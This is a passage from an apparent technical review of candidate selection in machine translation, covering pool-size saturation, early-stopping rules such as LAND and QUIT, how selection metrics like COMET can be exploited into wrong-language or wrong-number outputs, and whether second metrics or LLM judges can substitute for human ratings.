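With TowerPlus-2B, about 60% of sentences had reached their saturation point by 128 candidates. A fixed pool of 128 is therefore larger than necessary for many sentences and too small for the other 40%, at least as measured by COMET-22. In the example where the metric is only noisy, every sentence would saturate at about 600 candidates, so most of the real curves flatten sooner.

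However, a saturation point depends on the largest pool in the experiment. If the noisy example went up to 10,000 candidates instead of 1,024, the same curve would saturate at more than 4,000. The formula also can't distinguish a score that levels off from one that falls. If a sentence's score rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and then falls back to 0.75, the sentence counts as saturated when its score first reaches 0.7475, on the way up. If the full pool gives a worse score than a single candidate, the total gain is negative, and the sentence counts as saturated at N = 1.

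The results suggest that such losses are common even when the average score rises. Going from 8 to 256 candidates with reranking raised the average COMET-22 score for Russian by 0.01 with Qwen3-8B. The half of the sentences with the largest gains improved by 0.04 on average, so the other half must have lost about 0.02 on average. The same calculation gives losses of about 0.02 for the 4B generator and 0.03 for the 1.7B one. Some of this is chance, since COMET-22 rarely gives two good translations the same score.

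All of these gains are in COMET-22 rather than human judgements, and under MBR that is also the selection metric.

Garcia Gilabert and colleagues also tested whether anything predicts which sentences need a large pool. The best early predictor of total gain was the generator's uncertainty about each next token during greedy decoding. For TowerPlus-2B, its rank correlation with total gain was 0.69 under MBR and 0.43 under reranking. Its correlation with the saturation point was only 0.13 and 0.00, so it can help identify sentences that will benefit from more candidates but not how many they need. In a smaller test with Qwen3-1.7B and MBR with COMET-22, its correlation with total gain fell from 0.49 to 0.27 when they measured the gain with a small version of XCOMET instead of COMET-22.

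### Stopping when the score settles

Because the right pool size is hard to choose in advance, two methods from 2026 set it while the pool is growing, based on the selection metric's scores.

LAND, by Oostermeijer and Jones, works with reranking. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, describe its stopping rule. LAND first fits a mixture of score distributions to a set of calibration inputs. For a new input it draws candidates, updates its estimate of how that input's scores are distributed, and works out how much one more candidate would improve the best score so far, s*, on average:

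$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(S - s^*,\, 0)\big].$$

It stops when this expected improvement falls below a fixed threshold, which the developer sets to give the pools a chosen average size.

For example, suppose an input's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and LAND stops when the expected improvement from one more candidate is below 0.001. If the best candidate so far is one standard deviation above the mean, the expected improvement is 0.0042, so LAND continues. At two standard deviations, it is 0.0004, so LAND stops.

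QUIT makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, use it with both reranking and MBR, in the following steps:

1. Generate 8 candidates, add them to the pool and record the best selection score in the pool.
2. Repeat until there are w recorded scores, where w is the window size.
3. Stop and return the current winner if the highest and lowest of these scores differ by no more than 0.001.
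4. Otherwise clear the record and start a new window, up to a maximum of 512 candidates.

With w = 4, QUIT compares four successive best scores after every 32 candidates. If the first four are 0.801, 0.812, 0.812 and 0.815, the highest and lowest differ by 0.014, so it continues. If the next four are 0.8150, 0.8150, 0.8153 and 0.8153, the difference is only 0.0003, so it stops at 64 candidates.

Chen and colleagues tested QUIT on WMT24 and WMT25 texts in 19 language pairs, with Qwen3-8B and two translation models, TranslateGemma and Hy-MT2. With w = 8, the whole process ran 3.4 to 4.1 times as fast as with all 512 candidates for QE reranking, and 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast for MBR.

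The speedup for reranking is about what the rule would achieve with scores that contained no information at all. Suppose the scores are random numbers without ties and the tolerance is zero. QUIT then stops at the first window in which no new candidate takes the top score after the window's first batch. For window b, the probability of this is

$$\frac{(b-1)\,w + 1}{b\,w},$$

whatever distribution the numbers come from. The table compares the resulting savings with the speedups Chen and colleagues measured for QE reranking on WMT24.

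| Window size | Average pool with random scores | Saving with random scores | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68 | 7.6× | 8.2–9.2× |
| 8 | 154 | 3.3× | 3.6–4.1× |
| 16 | 322 | 1.6× | 1.7–1.9× |

The measured speedups are slightly higher, perhaps because the real rule ignores tiny improvements and real pools contain duplicates. They also measure time rather than the number of candidates. But the match is close, and any best score tends to settle as the pool grows, so the speedup is no evidence that QUIT detects sentences whose translations have stopped improving.

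Garcia Gilabert and colleagues tested this kind of stability more directly. Under reranking, it was a modest predictor of the gain from doubling the pool, though among the better ones tested. It was a poor guide to which sentences to expand from 8 to 256 candidates. With Qwen3-1.7B and reranking, the 10% of sentences ranked highest by stability gained 0.03 in COMET-22, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for a random 10% and 0.13 to 0.18 for the 10% that gained most.

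The best score may even stop changing because of a bad selection. If a faulty output gets a score that no other candidate can match, QUIT returns that output at the end of the next full window. LAND would also stop, because the expected improvement over such a high score is close to zero. However, both methods keep pools small, which makes a faulty output less likely to appear. If 1 output in 1,000 is faulty, the chance that a pool contains one is 40% with 512 candidates and about 14% with 154.

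### Did stopping early cost any quality?

QUIT aims to match the translation that the full pool would have produced. Chen and colleagues define the risk of stopping early as

$$\big|\,q(\text{early winner}) - q(\text{winner from 512})\,\big|,$$

where q is quality measured against a human reference. Because this is an absolute difference, stopping early also counts as a risk when the early winner is the better translation.

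The quality tests likewise check whether the average scores with and without QUIT differ by less than a small margin, either 0.05 or 0.02 standard deviations of the segment scores. With w = 8, all the MBR results on WMT24 were within the stricter margin, and most of the reranking results were within at least the wider one. The evaluation uses automatic metrics, including GEMBA, which has a large language model mark errors in the style of MQM.

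The exceptions include the following WMT24 results for QE reranking with Hy-MT2, the best-scoring of the three generators. Pool sizes are estimated by dividing 512 by the speedup. Lower is better for MetricX, and closer to zero is better for GEMBA.

| Rule | Average pool, approx. | CometKiwi (selection) | XCOMET | MetricX | ChrF++ | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUIT, w = 4 | 56 | 0.8290 | 0.8814 | 2.98 | 48.77 | −2.03 |
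| QUIT, w = 8 | 124 | 0.8317 | 0.8821 | 2.96 | 48.54 | −2.06 |
| QUIT, w = 16 | 264 | 0.8342 | 0.8816 | 2.96 | 48.19 | −2.16 |
| Full pool | 512 | 0.8366 | 0.8801 | 2.98 | 47.67 | −2.37 |

As the pool grew, the selection score rose steadily, ChrF++ and GEMBA got worse, and XCOMET and MetricX hardly changed. QUIT failed the equivalence test on GEMBA at w = 4 and w = 8. If GEMBA tracks human judgement here, QUIT failed because its translations were better than those from the full pool, and the best pool size for this generator was at most a few dozen candidates.

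The pattern isn't universal. With Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three generators, GEMBA improved from −8.10 to −7.84 as the average pool grew from about 60 to about 300, then fell to −7.91 at 512. With MBR, Hy-MT2's GEMBA score stayed between −1.78 and −1.80 at every setting, better than any of its reranking results. These differences fit the earlier findings that selection helps less when the generator is already good and that MBR gives some protection against unusual candidates. However, the scores are based on errors marked by a language model, and professional translators have not rated these outputs.

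## Which errors does a larger pool make more likely?

In English-to-Icelandic translation, Tan and colleagues found that scores on all the neural metrics rose steadily as the pool grew from 1 to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU and ChrF++ dropped for every Qwen2.5 generator except the 72B model. The translations often switched into an unrelated language, such as Chinese.

The paper prints the winners for one randomly chosen sentence, about the oversight of jails:

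| N | CometKiwi score | Selected "Icelandic" translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 4 | 0.31 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 16 | 0.36 | Garbled Icelandic with some English |
| 64 | 0.36 | Garbled Icelandic with a Polish word |
| 256 | 0.41 | Garbled Icelandic with a long run of Chinese |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | Chinese, apart from the first two letters |

The last output is fluent Chinese and conveys most of the source, which none of the others do. CometKiwi's only inputs are the source and the translation, so it can't check whether the translation is in the language the user asked for. A reference doesn't fully solve this. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that COMET-22 can score output in the wrong language far above an empty line or a random sentence in the right language. That may be why the reference-based neural metrics rose too.

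Nobody collected human ratings for Icelandic. Even so, the score almost certainly didn't track quality in this example, because a translation with no Icelandic in it is useless to someone who reads only Icelandic, yet it scored almost twice as high as the winner at N = 256. The winners from smaller pools were also nearly useless, so human ratings would have had little room to fall.

For the rest of the test set, the evidence is the drop in BLEU and ChrF++. Such a drop is usually weak evidence, but it is stronger here because Chinese text shares almost no letter sequences with the Icelandic reference, while an Icelandic paraphrase would still share many.

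High-scoring Chinese candidates were probably rare for this sentence. The smaller pools were random draws from the same 1,024 candidates, so if ten of those had scored above 0.41, a pool of 256 would have missed all ten only about 5% of the time.

### Ignored errors and rewarded errors

Whether a larger pool makes an error more common among the winners depends on whether candidates with the error tend to score higher or lower than the rest. A metric can therefore be poor at detecting an error without the error becoming more common as the pool grows. Suppose 5% of a generator's samples contain some error, and scores follow a normal distribution. The table shows how many best-of-N winners would contain the error.

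| Candidates with the error score | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 128 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation lower | 5% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| The same | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 5% | 9% | 15% | 20% |

An error becomes more common as the pool grows only if it tends to appear in higher-scoring candidates. The error itself doesn't have to raise the score; for example, a mistranslation may come with smoother wording that does, as in the accuracy errors that professionals marked in Gemini's translations. An error unrelated to the score stays as common as in random samples, which can still be more common than in greedy or beam search output.

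### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, looked for errors that COMET misses. They drew 100 unrestricted samples for each of about 1,000 sentences in each direction between German and English, then ran MBR decoding with different metrics on the same samples. In one example, about a guitarist who left his band in 1970, MBR with ChrF++ chose a translation with the correct year, while MBR with COMET chose one with 1980.

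To measure this at scale, they scored how well the numbers in each translation matched those in the source and how well the personal names matched those in the reference, with 100 being a perfect match. They also checked by hand which of the flagged number mismatches were real errors.

| Selected by | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German | Real number errors |
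|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | – |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 | 4.4% |
| MBR with ChrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 | 4.6% |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 version | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 7.2% |
| MBR with COMET, 2021 version | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 16.6% |

Translations chosen with the 2021 version of COMET, which its developers trained on MQM scores, contained almost four times as many wrong numbers as those chosen with BLEU from the same samples.

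A second experiment helps explain why. Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to a human translation and measured how much its average score against the 100 samples dropped under the 2020 version of COMET. The average drop was 0.037 for a changed number, 0.068 for a changed name and 0.232 for a changed random noun. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence typically differed by 0.111, about three times the drop for a changed number. A candidate with the wrong year can therefore easily outscore a correct one because of its wording.

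The penalty for a wrong number nearly doubled, to 0.068, when the comparison used human references and the changes were made to beam search output. The penalty for a wrong noun also rose, to 0.360, so poor stand-in references explain only part of the problem.

These results put number errors near the middle row of the earlier table. A larger pool shouldn't make them more common than in random samples unless they come with wording that COMET overrates. The study can't confirm this, because it used a single pool size and compared the winners with beam search rather than with random samples.

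Retraining with about 61,000 added examples, which had altered numbers or names and lowered target scores, helped a little. With the largest penalty, number matching improved from 90.3 to 92.7 for translation into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German, but at least one of the two overlap metrics still did better in each direction. No known study has repeated the test with MetricX or recent versions of COMET, so it is unclear whether newer metrics now match numbers as well as the overlap metrics do.

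### Length and common words

With length there is a direct comparison between selected translations and random samples. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, ran MBR on 100 samples with several overlap metrics, including versions of chrF that differ in a single setting, β:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

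P is the share of the output's character sequences that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. A high β gives more weight to R, which favours longer outputs, and a low β favours shorter ones. The average lengths for German to French were:

| Translation | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Human reference | 20.19 |
| Random sample | 19.99 |
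| Beam search | 19.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 19.55 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 0.5 | 18.02 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 2 | 20.89 |

Random samples had almost the right length, so the selection introduced the length bias. Changing β from 0.5 to 2 made the selected translations 16% longer. Symmetric metrics, which weight precision and recall equally, still led to translations that were too short on average.

MBR also shifted word choice toward common words, though less than beam search did. Random samples used common and rare words about as often as the training data did. A rare word appears in few of the other samples, so a candidate that contains it overlaps less with them and scores lower.

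MBR mostly avoided some other faults in the same experiments. When around 10% of the training examples were copies of the source sentence, about half of the beam search outputs were copies too, compared with less than 10% of the MBR outputs. MBR also returned fewer translations unrelated to the source. Nobody rated any of these translations. On familiar text, MBR's automatic metric scores were close to beam search's but not higher.

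Learned metrics also have length biases. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,759 pairs of translations that differed in length but that two professional annotators independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter version better half the time.

| Metric | Shorter version scored better, out of English | Shorter version scored better, into English |
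|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 in QE mode | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

CometKiwi's average of 60.4% ranges from 50.0% for Arabic to 75.7% for Japanese. In the normal model, the average corresponds to an advantage of a little under 0.4 standard deviations, so best-of-N with CometKiwi should return shorter English translations as the pool grows. The annotators found the versions equally good, so choosing a shorter one isn't an error in itself, but it is harmful when that candidate leaves something out. The reward models for summaries had the opposite bias and overrated long candidates.

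Larger versions of MetricX-24 were no less biased. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying the prediction by the length, did help. But Zhang and colleagues show this improvement on a different bias, in which metrics give lower scores to flawless translations as the source passage gets longer. That bias has little effect on which candidate wins, because all the candidates in a pool translate the same source. It is still unknown whether the same training also removes the preference for shorter candidates.

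### Errors that only a stronger search finds

Some of the most striking failures come from methods that go far beyond sampling. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a generator to raise the BLEURT scores of its translations. From English to German, it eventually translated 1,075 of the 3,003 test sentences, despite their unrelated meanings, as one of two nearly identical versions of an ungrammatical hotel review. The review praises the location and the "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful") staff.

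BLEURT gave one version 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was the letter "a". Both scores exceed the 0.79 average that BLEURT selections received against genuine references in the 2021 MBR experiment. Yan and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, which contain many similar hotel reviews. Training against BARTScore, another neural metric, instead produced translations that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

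MBR would offer little protection against such a text, but the text is unlikely to enter the pool because a generator with ordinary training would almost never write a hotel review as the translation of a news sentence. If each sample has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the review, the chance that a pool of 1,024 candidates contains it is still only about one in a billion.

Yan and colleagues prevented the collapse by training against the average of BLEURT and either COMET or BERTScore. The generator then gave a different translation for every test sentence, as the human translators had. Mixing in the usual training objective, which rewards the generator for predicting the reference word by word, also worked. They checked both remedies only with automatic metrics.

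In *Breeding Machine Translations* (Jon and Bojar, 2023), the search changes the candidates and leaves the generator alone. It works as follows:

1. Generate 40 English translations of a Czech sentence, half by beam search and half by sampling, and copy each one 50 times to get a population of 2,000.
2. Repeatedly draw three texts at random and keep the highest-scoring one as a parent.
3. Swap the endings of some pairs of parents, and randomly replace, add or delete words.
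4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 300 generations.

This means scoring up to 600,000 texts per sentence. The averages below cover 150 sentences, with the 2020 QE version of COMET as the selection metric. UniTE is a separate metric that uses a human reference, and higher scores are better for both.

| Method | COMET-QE (selection) | UniTE |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable of the 40 | 0.244 | 0.300 |
| Best of the 40 by COMET-QE | 0.384 | 0.327 |
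| Evolution, with words from the candidates and a dictionary | 0.555 | 0.032 |
| Evolution, with any English word | 0.551 | −0.326 |

Ordinary reranking raised both the selection score and the UniTE score, whereas evolution raised the selection score much further but made the UniTE score collapse. Almost all of the evolved translations (99%) were not among the original 40 candidates. No people rated the results, but some were clearly wrong. For example, "Model was killed by chef" became "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". COMET-QE gives high scores to unusual words and made-up names.

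COMET was harder to exploit when it had access to a reference. In a separate test that allowed any English word, the UniTE score fell for 142 of the 150 sentences when the search optimized COMET-QE, but for only 57 when it optimized COMET with the human reference. The stronger search could also raise UniTE scores. With the sum of COMET, COMET-QE and BLEU as the objective, evolution reached a UniTE score of 0.395, compared with 0.369 for reranking the same 40 candidates.

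These two studies show that the metrics have severe faults, but not that any realistic pool would contain candidates that trigger them. The findings matter more for methods that build new sentences from several candidates, such as QE-fusion, although QE-fusion's edits are much more limited than Jon and Bojar's.

### The wrong language in 2026

The gap seen in Icelandic persists with newer metrics. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) needed substitute references for 16 language pairs. They used seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to translate 3,277 documents under various prompts, producing up to 26 candidates per document. For each document, they picked the candidate with the best average rank on MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL.

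A language identification program flagged 154 of the selected translations as in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms where the program mistook Indonesian for Malay. The real errors were concentrated in a few languages with a better-resourced neighbour. Of the 198 translations into Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Of the 198 into Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly always Russian.

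Averaging ranks worked well with ten metrics in the 2024 human study, but here there were only two metrics, and neither reliably penalized translations in the wrong language. The team also used MBR with COMET to choose whichever of the top three candidates agreed most with the others, but 87 flagged translations remained, probably because several candidates were in the same wrong language and scored well against one another.

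The remedy that worked came from outside the metrics. The selector converts each candidate's MetricX score to z, the number of standard deviations above the pool average (with the sign turned so that higher is better). If the program finds the wrong language with confidence p, the selector uses

$$z - 3p.$$

The penalty lowers a Russian candidate with a z of 1.6 and a confidence of 0.95 to −1.25, so it loses to a Kazakh candidate at 1.4. It cut the selector's flagged translations from 162 to zero. The average MetricX error score worsened by only 0.05, so the wrong-language candidates had been winning by small margins.

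The penalty depends on accurate language identification, and it sometimes lowers the score of correct Indonesian. A single label per document might also miss text that changes language partway through, like the Icelandic winner at N = 256. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* recommends a similar check for evaluation, with a score of zero for any output in an unexpected language.

Human judges later gave ESA scores to the translations this corrected selector had chosen. The ones from GPT-5.5 or Gemini scored within two points of the strongest systems in the WMT 2026 task. The ones from an open model specialized in translation scored 14 to 17 points lower than those systems, and 24 points lower on transcripts of speech. Gemini's own entry scored about the same on both groups of documents (82.8 and 82.5), so harder documents don't explain the gap.

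Every document's pool also included candidates from the stronger models, so for these documents people would probably have preferred the output selected from a smaller pool without the specialized models. Kanojia and colleagues warn that developers may have tuned some of the models on the same family of metrics the selector uses. If so, including those models added candidates that MetricX was especially likely to overrate.

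## Can another automatic metric stand in for human judges?

Researchers usually check a pool-size curve with a second automatic metric because human ratings cost too much. This works only if the second metric's errors are unrelated to those of the selection metric, though the second metric doesn't have to be very accurate.

Write each score as quality plus an error:

$$S = Q + E_S, \qquad T = Q + E_T$$

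S is the selection metric and T the second metric. A candidate with a very high S usually has high quality, a lucky error, or some of both. If the two errors are independent, the luck doesn't carry over to T, which then rises by as much as quality does on average. If they are correlated, T picks up some of the luck as well. For normally distributed quality and errors,

$$\frac{\text{rise in } T}{\text{rise in } Q} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(E_S, E_T)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}.$$

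In the earlier example of a noisy metric, score and quality had a correlation of 0.4, so the variance of the error was 5.25 times the variance of quality. Suppose the second metric is equally noisy. The table shows the gain it would measure for best-of-128, where quality actually rises by 1.04 standard deviations.

| Correlation between the errors | Gain on the second metric |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.60 |
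| −0.19 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 |
| 0.3 | 2.67 |
| 1 (the selection metric itself) | 6.48 |

A correlation of 0.3 between the two metrics' errors makes the quality gain look more than two and a half times its actual size. The correlation can also be negative. If the selection metric overrates free rewordings and the second metric underrates them, the second metric's score can fall while quality rises.

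In this model the inflation is the same factor at every pool size, so the second metric's curve has the right shape but is too high. Rare faults are a bigger problem when both metrics overrate the same faulty outputs, because the second curve can then keep rising while quality falls. If only the selection metric overrates them, even a noisy second metric will show the fall, given enough inputs.

Two metrics' scores correlate partly because both follow quality, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether the metrics also share errors. Finding that out takes human ratings.

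### Why the errors overlap

Most learned translation metrics train on the same human ratings, from the yearly WMT evaluations, so they can all learn the same rater habits. Many also start from similar pretrained networks. COMET, CometKiwi and XCOMET build on closely related encoders from the XLM-R family, which can already turn text into numbers before any training on ratings. MetricX starts from a different network, mT5, but learns from much the same ratings.

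Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured what this does to evaluation scores. They drew 20 candidates per source from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and selected by MBR with one metric at a time. These are some of their English-to-Chinese results on the WMT23 test set (lower is better for MetricX):

| Selected by | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX |
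|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 1.40 |
| chrF | **43.45** | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 86.76 | 1.42 |
| COMET | 39.75 | **88.38** | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | **74.33** | 81.65 | 87.61 | **1.29** |

Selecting with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points. According to a conversion that Pombal and colleagues cite, people would normally prefer a system with that large a lead more than 90% of the time. But BLEURT fell slightly, and chrF fell by 3.5 points. CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX all improved, so an experimenter who checked with one of those three would have reported a success. Nobody rated these translations, so it's unclear whether that conclusion would have been wrong. COMET and BLEURT moved in opposite directions only in this language pair. In the other three pairs the team tested, all the neural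 metrics agreed. A second test with 50 candidates and the 70B version of Tower led to similar conclusions.

Individual translations provide clearer evidence. As a control, the team compared greedy translations from the 70B and 7B models, neither of which were selected with a metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for over 70% of the translations. When the team switched from greedy decoding to MBR with COMET, that share was about 63%, and for roughly a third of the translations COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET, though less strongly. The human study by Kovacs and colleagues also found that neural metrics overrate translations selected with other neural metrics.

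Errors in chrF could partly explain a gap between COMET and chrF. Pombal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with human scores from WMT24, again for English to Chinese. Judged against the human scores, COMET overrated Tower's entry, which used MBR with COMET, relative to GPT-4's. This is the study's most direct evidence of interference, but the control, GPT-4, is a different model, so some of the gap may come from differences between the models rather than from the selection.

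Interference also arises without any candidate pool. When the team used metrics to choose 80,000 training examples out of 10 million, each resulting model scored best on the metric used to choose its examples. The distortion was milder than with candidate selection, though, and filtering improved scores on most metrics. A metric can therefore influence a system's outputs through training data as well as through candidate selection, which matters when interpreting the rankings of whole systems.

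### Systems that dropped when people ranked them

Each year, WMT ranks translation systems first with automatic metrics and later with human judges, so its results can be used to test whether the metrics can stand in for the judges. In 2024, Tower-v2 with COMET-based MBR ranked first on the automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs. Human judges ranked the systems differently. In English to Chinese, for example, they put GPT-4 first.

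How far Tower dropped depends on the language. Pombal and colleagues score each metric by soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the metric and the human raters prefer one system to another. For a pair of systems it is

$$1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{metric}}|,$$

where each p is the p-value for the claim that the first system is better. If people give a p of 0.30 and the metric gives 0.02, the metric scores 0.72 for that pair.

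For the pairs that include Tower, several metrics have identical averages in most languages. The likely explanation is that each of them put Tower ahead of every rival with near certainty. In that case, one minus the average is simply the mean human p-value for "Tower is better":

| English into | Metric accuracy | Implied mean human p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Chinese | 0.902 | 0.098 |
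| Icelandic | 0.778 | 0.222 |
| Spanish | 0.694 | 0.306 |
| Japanese | 0.548 | 0.452 |

Human judges agreed that Tower was better than nearly all its rivals in Czech, but in Japanese they either could hardly tell it apart from the others or preferred nearly half of them. Tower's first place in the automatic ranking was therefore right for Czech and nearly useless for Japanese, and no one could have told the two cases apart from the metric scores.

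The same thing happened a year later with a broader set of metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human evaluation placed it considerably below the top-rated systems, although it was in the winning group for 10 language pairs within the constrained track, which limits the training data. The overall winner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out ahead in 14 pairs but had ranked behind Shy-hunyuan-MT on the automatic metrics for nearly every pair.

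The drop can't be attributed to candidate selection alone, because entrants can also use metrics to filter training data or as training rewards. Chen and colleagues note that nearly all top systems at recent WMT tasks used reranking, either at inference or to build training data.

WMT's procedure can also hide cases where the metrics underrate a system that people would have liked. In 2025 the organisers used the automatic ranking to decide which systems people would rate, aiming for 18 per language pair. An underrated system might never have reached a human rater, and its automatic rank would then have been its official rank.

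### Correcting an inflated score

MintAdjust, the remedy from Pombal and colleagues, tries to work out what score a translation would have received if nobody had selected for it. For translations selected with COMET, it works as follows:

1. Take translations that no metric helped to select, such as greedy ones.
2. Score them with COMET and with several other metrics.
3. Train a regression model to predict the COMET score from the other scores.
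4. Score the selected translations with the other metrics, and replace their COMET scores with the model's predictions.

Suppose greedy translations with a MetricX error of about 1 and an XCOMET score of about 90 have an average COMET score of 86. If a selected translation has those same two scores but a COMET score of 90, the method would adjust its COMET score to about 86. The method needs no human ratings, but it relies on the other metrics, whose scores may also be inflated. The hope is that smaller errors from several metrics partly cancel.

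Pombal and colleagues tested it on Tower's WMT24 entry, with chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX as inputs. The regression model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees. The table gives soft pairwise accuracy for system pairs that include Tower, averaged over the 11 language pairs. The strong rivals are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Score | All rivals | Strong rivals |
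|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, unadjusted | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET, adjusted by MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The COMET row shows that COMET ranked Tower about as accurately as XCOMET or MetricX did, and slightly more accurately against strong rivals, even though COMET had selected Tower's translations. Switching to another learned metric, the usual advice, would not have helped here.

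MintAdjust's own improvement is tiny, at 0.0001 against all rivals and 0.007 against strong rivals. The second figure comes from at most 32 comparisons, three per language pair except Icelandic, which had two because Gemini was missing. Accuracy changed more in individual languages, rising from 0.548 to 0.602 in Japanese but falling from 0.814 to 0.715 in Ukrainian. A version that used only reference-based metrics and trained on all the other systems reached 0.866. This was a clear improvement, but that version was the best of many tried on the same test data, so it will probably do less well elsewhere.

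MintAdjust also beat MetaMetrics-MT, which learns to combine metric scores from human ratings of earlier translations, both against all rivals and against strong ones. Learning from human ratings of ordinary translations doesn't help much when the task is to judge translations selected from a candidate pool.

No known study has applied MintAdjust to a curve over pool sizes. The random forest predicts by averaging COMET scores from the greedy translations it was trained on, so it can't score a winner from 1,024 candidates higher than the best of those translations, even if the winner deserves it. The adjusted curve could level off for that reason alone.

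### Word overlap

BLEU and chrF aren't trained on ratings and don't use an encoder, so they are the most obvious candidates for an independent check, but their record is mixed. They detected the language mixing in the Icelandic experiment, which every neural metric missed. However, BLEU scores fell on MBR translations that professionals preferred.

The Tower data show the same unreliability. Averaged over all languages, chrF was by far the worst metric in the table above. Its accuracy was 0.31 for English to Czech, compared with 0.998 for the neural metrics. But for English to Japanese its accuracy was 0.77, well above the 0.55 of most neural metrics, and chrF had the highest accuracy of all for English to Icelandic, Czech to Ukrainian and Japanese to Chinese. It also beat MintAdjust in these last four language pairs.

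Selecting with a neural metric tends to lower chrF, because the winning translations use wording further from the reference. This would explain the pattern, since Tower's use of MBR would lower its chrF rank whether or not its translations were good. chrF was wrong where people rated Tower highly, as in Czech, and looked accurate where they didn't. Pombal and colleagues raise the possibility of this bias but leave open how much of the drop in chrF is due to it and how much to a real loss of quality.

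Overlap metrics are therefore best for catching gross faults. A drop of several points is a reason to read the translations or run a language identification program on them, but it shouldn't count as a finding about quality. MintAdjust had an accuracy of 0.61 with only overlap metrics as inputs, so these metrics aren't enough for the correction on their own.

### Language models as judges

A large language model that receives instructions to find translation errors is a different kind of evaluator from a metric trained on ratings. WMT25 gives some idea of how different. Its automatic ranking averaged three learned metrics and two judges called GEMBA-ESA, one running on GPT-4.1 and the other on Command A. Kocmi and colleagues counted strong disagreements, in which one of the five scored a translation lowest and another scored it highest, with a gap of more than five tenths of the ranking between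 them. Adding up the published counts for each type of pair gives these averages:

| Pair of evaluators | Strong disagreements per pair |
|---|---|
| The two language-model judges | 9,600 |
| Two learned metrics | 11,300 |
| A judge and a learned metric | 16,200 |

The LLM judges disagree with learned metrics more often than learned metrics disagree with one another, which would be expected if the judges' errors are more independent. Random noise in the judges could also cause this disagreement, but it wouldn't make them more useful. The two judges were the most similar pair, even though they run on models from different companies, so a second judge adds less than one might expect.

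When Chen and colleagues tested early stopping, they reranked with CometKiwi and, for this reason, chose GEMBA on Gemma 4 as the judge. The next table uses their results to show how scores changed from an average pool of about 60 candidates to the full 512. Signs are adjusted so that a positive change always means the larger pool did better, and XCOMET is on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Generator and test set | XCOMET | MetricX | ChrF++ | GEMBA |
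|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, WMT24 | +1.21 | +0.29 | −1.11 | +0.19 |
| TranslateGemma, WMT24 | +0.36 | +0.03 | −0.98 | −0.14 |
| Hy-MT2, WMT24 | −0.13 | 0.00 | −1.10 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3, WMT25 | +1.73 | +0.78 | −1.49 | +0.36 |
| TranslateGemma, WMT25 | +0.69 | +0.12 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| Hy-MT2, WMT25 | +0.68 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.23 |

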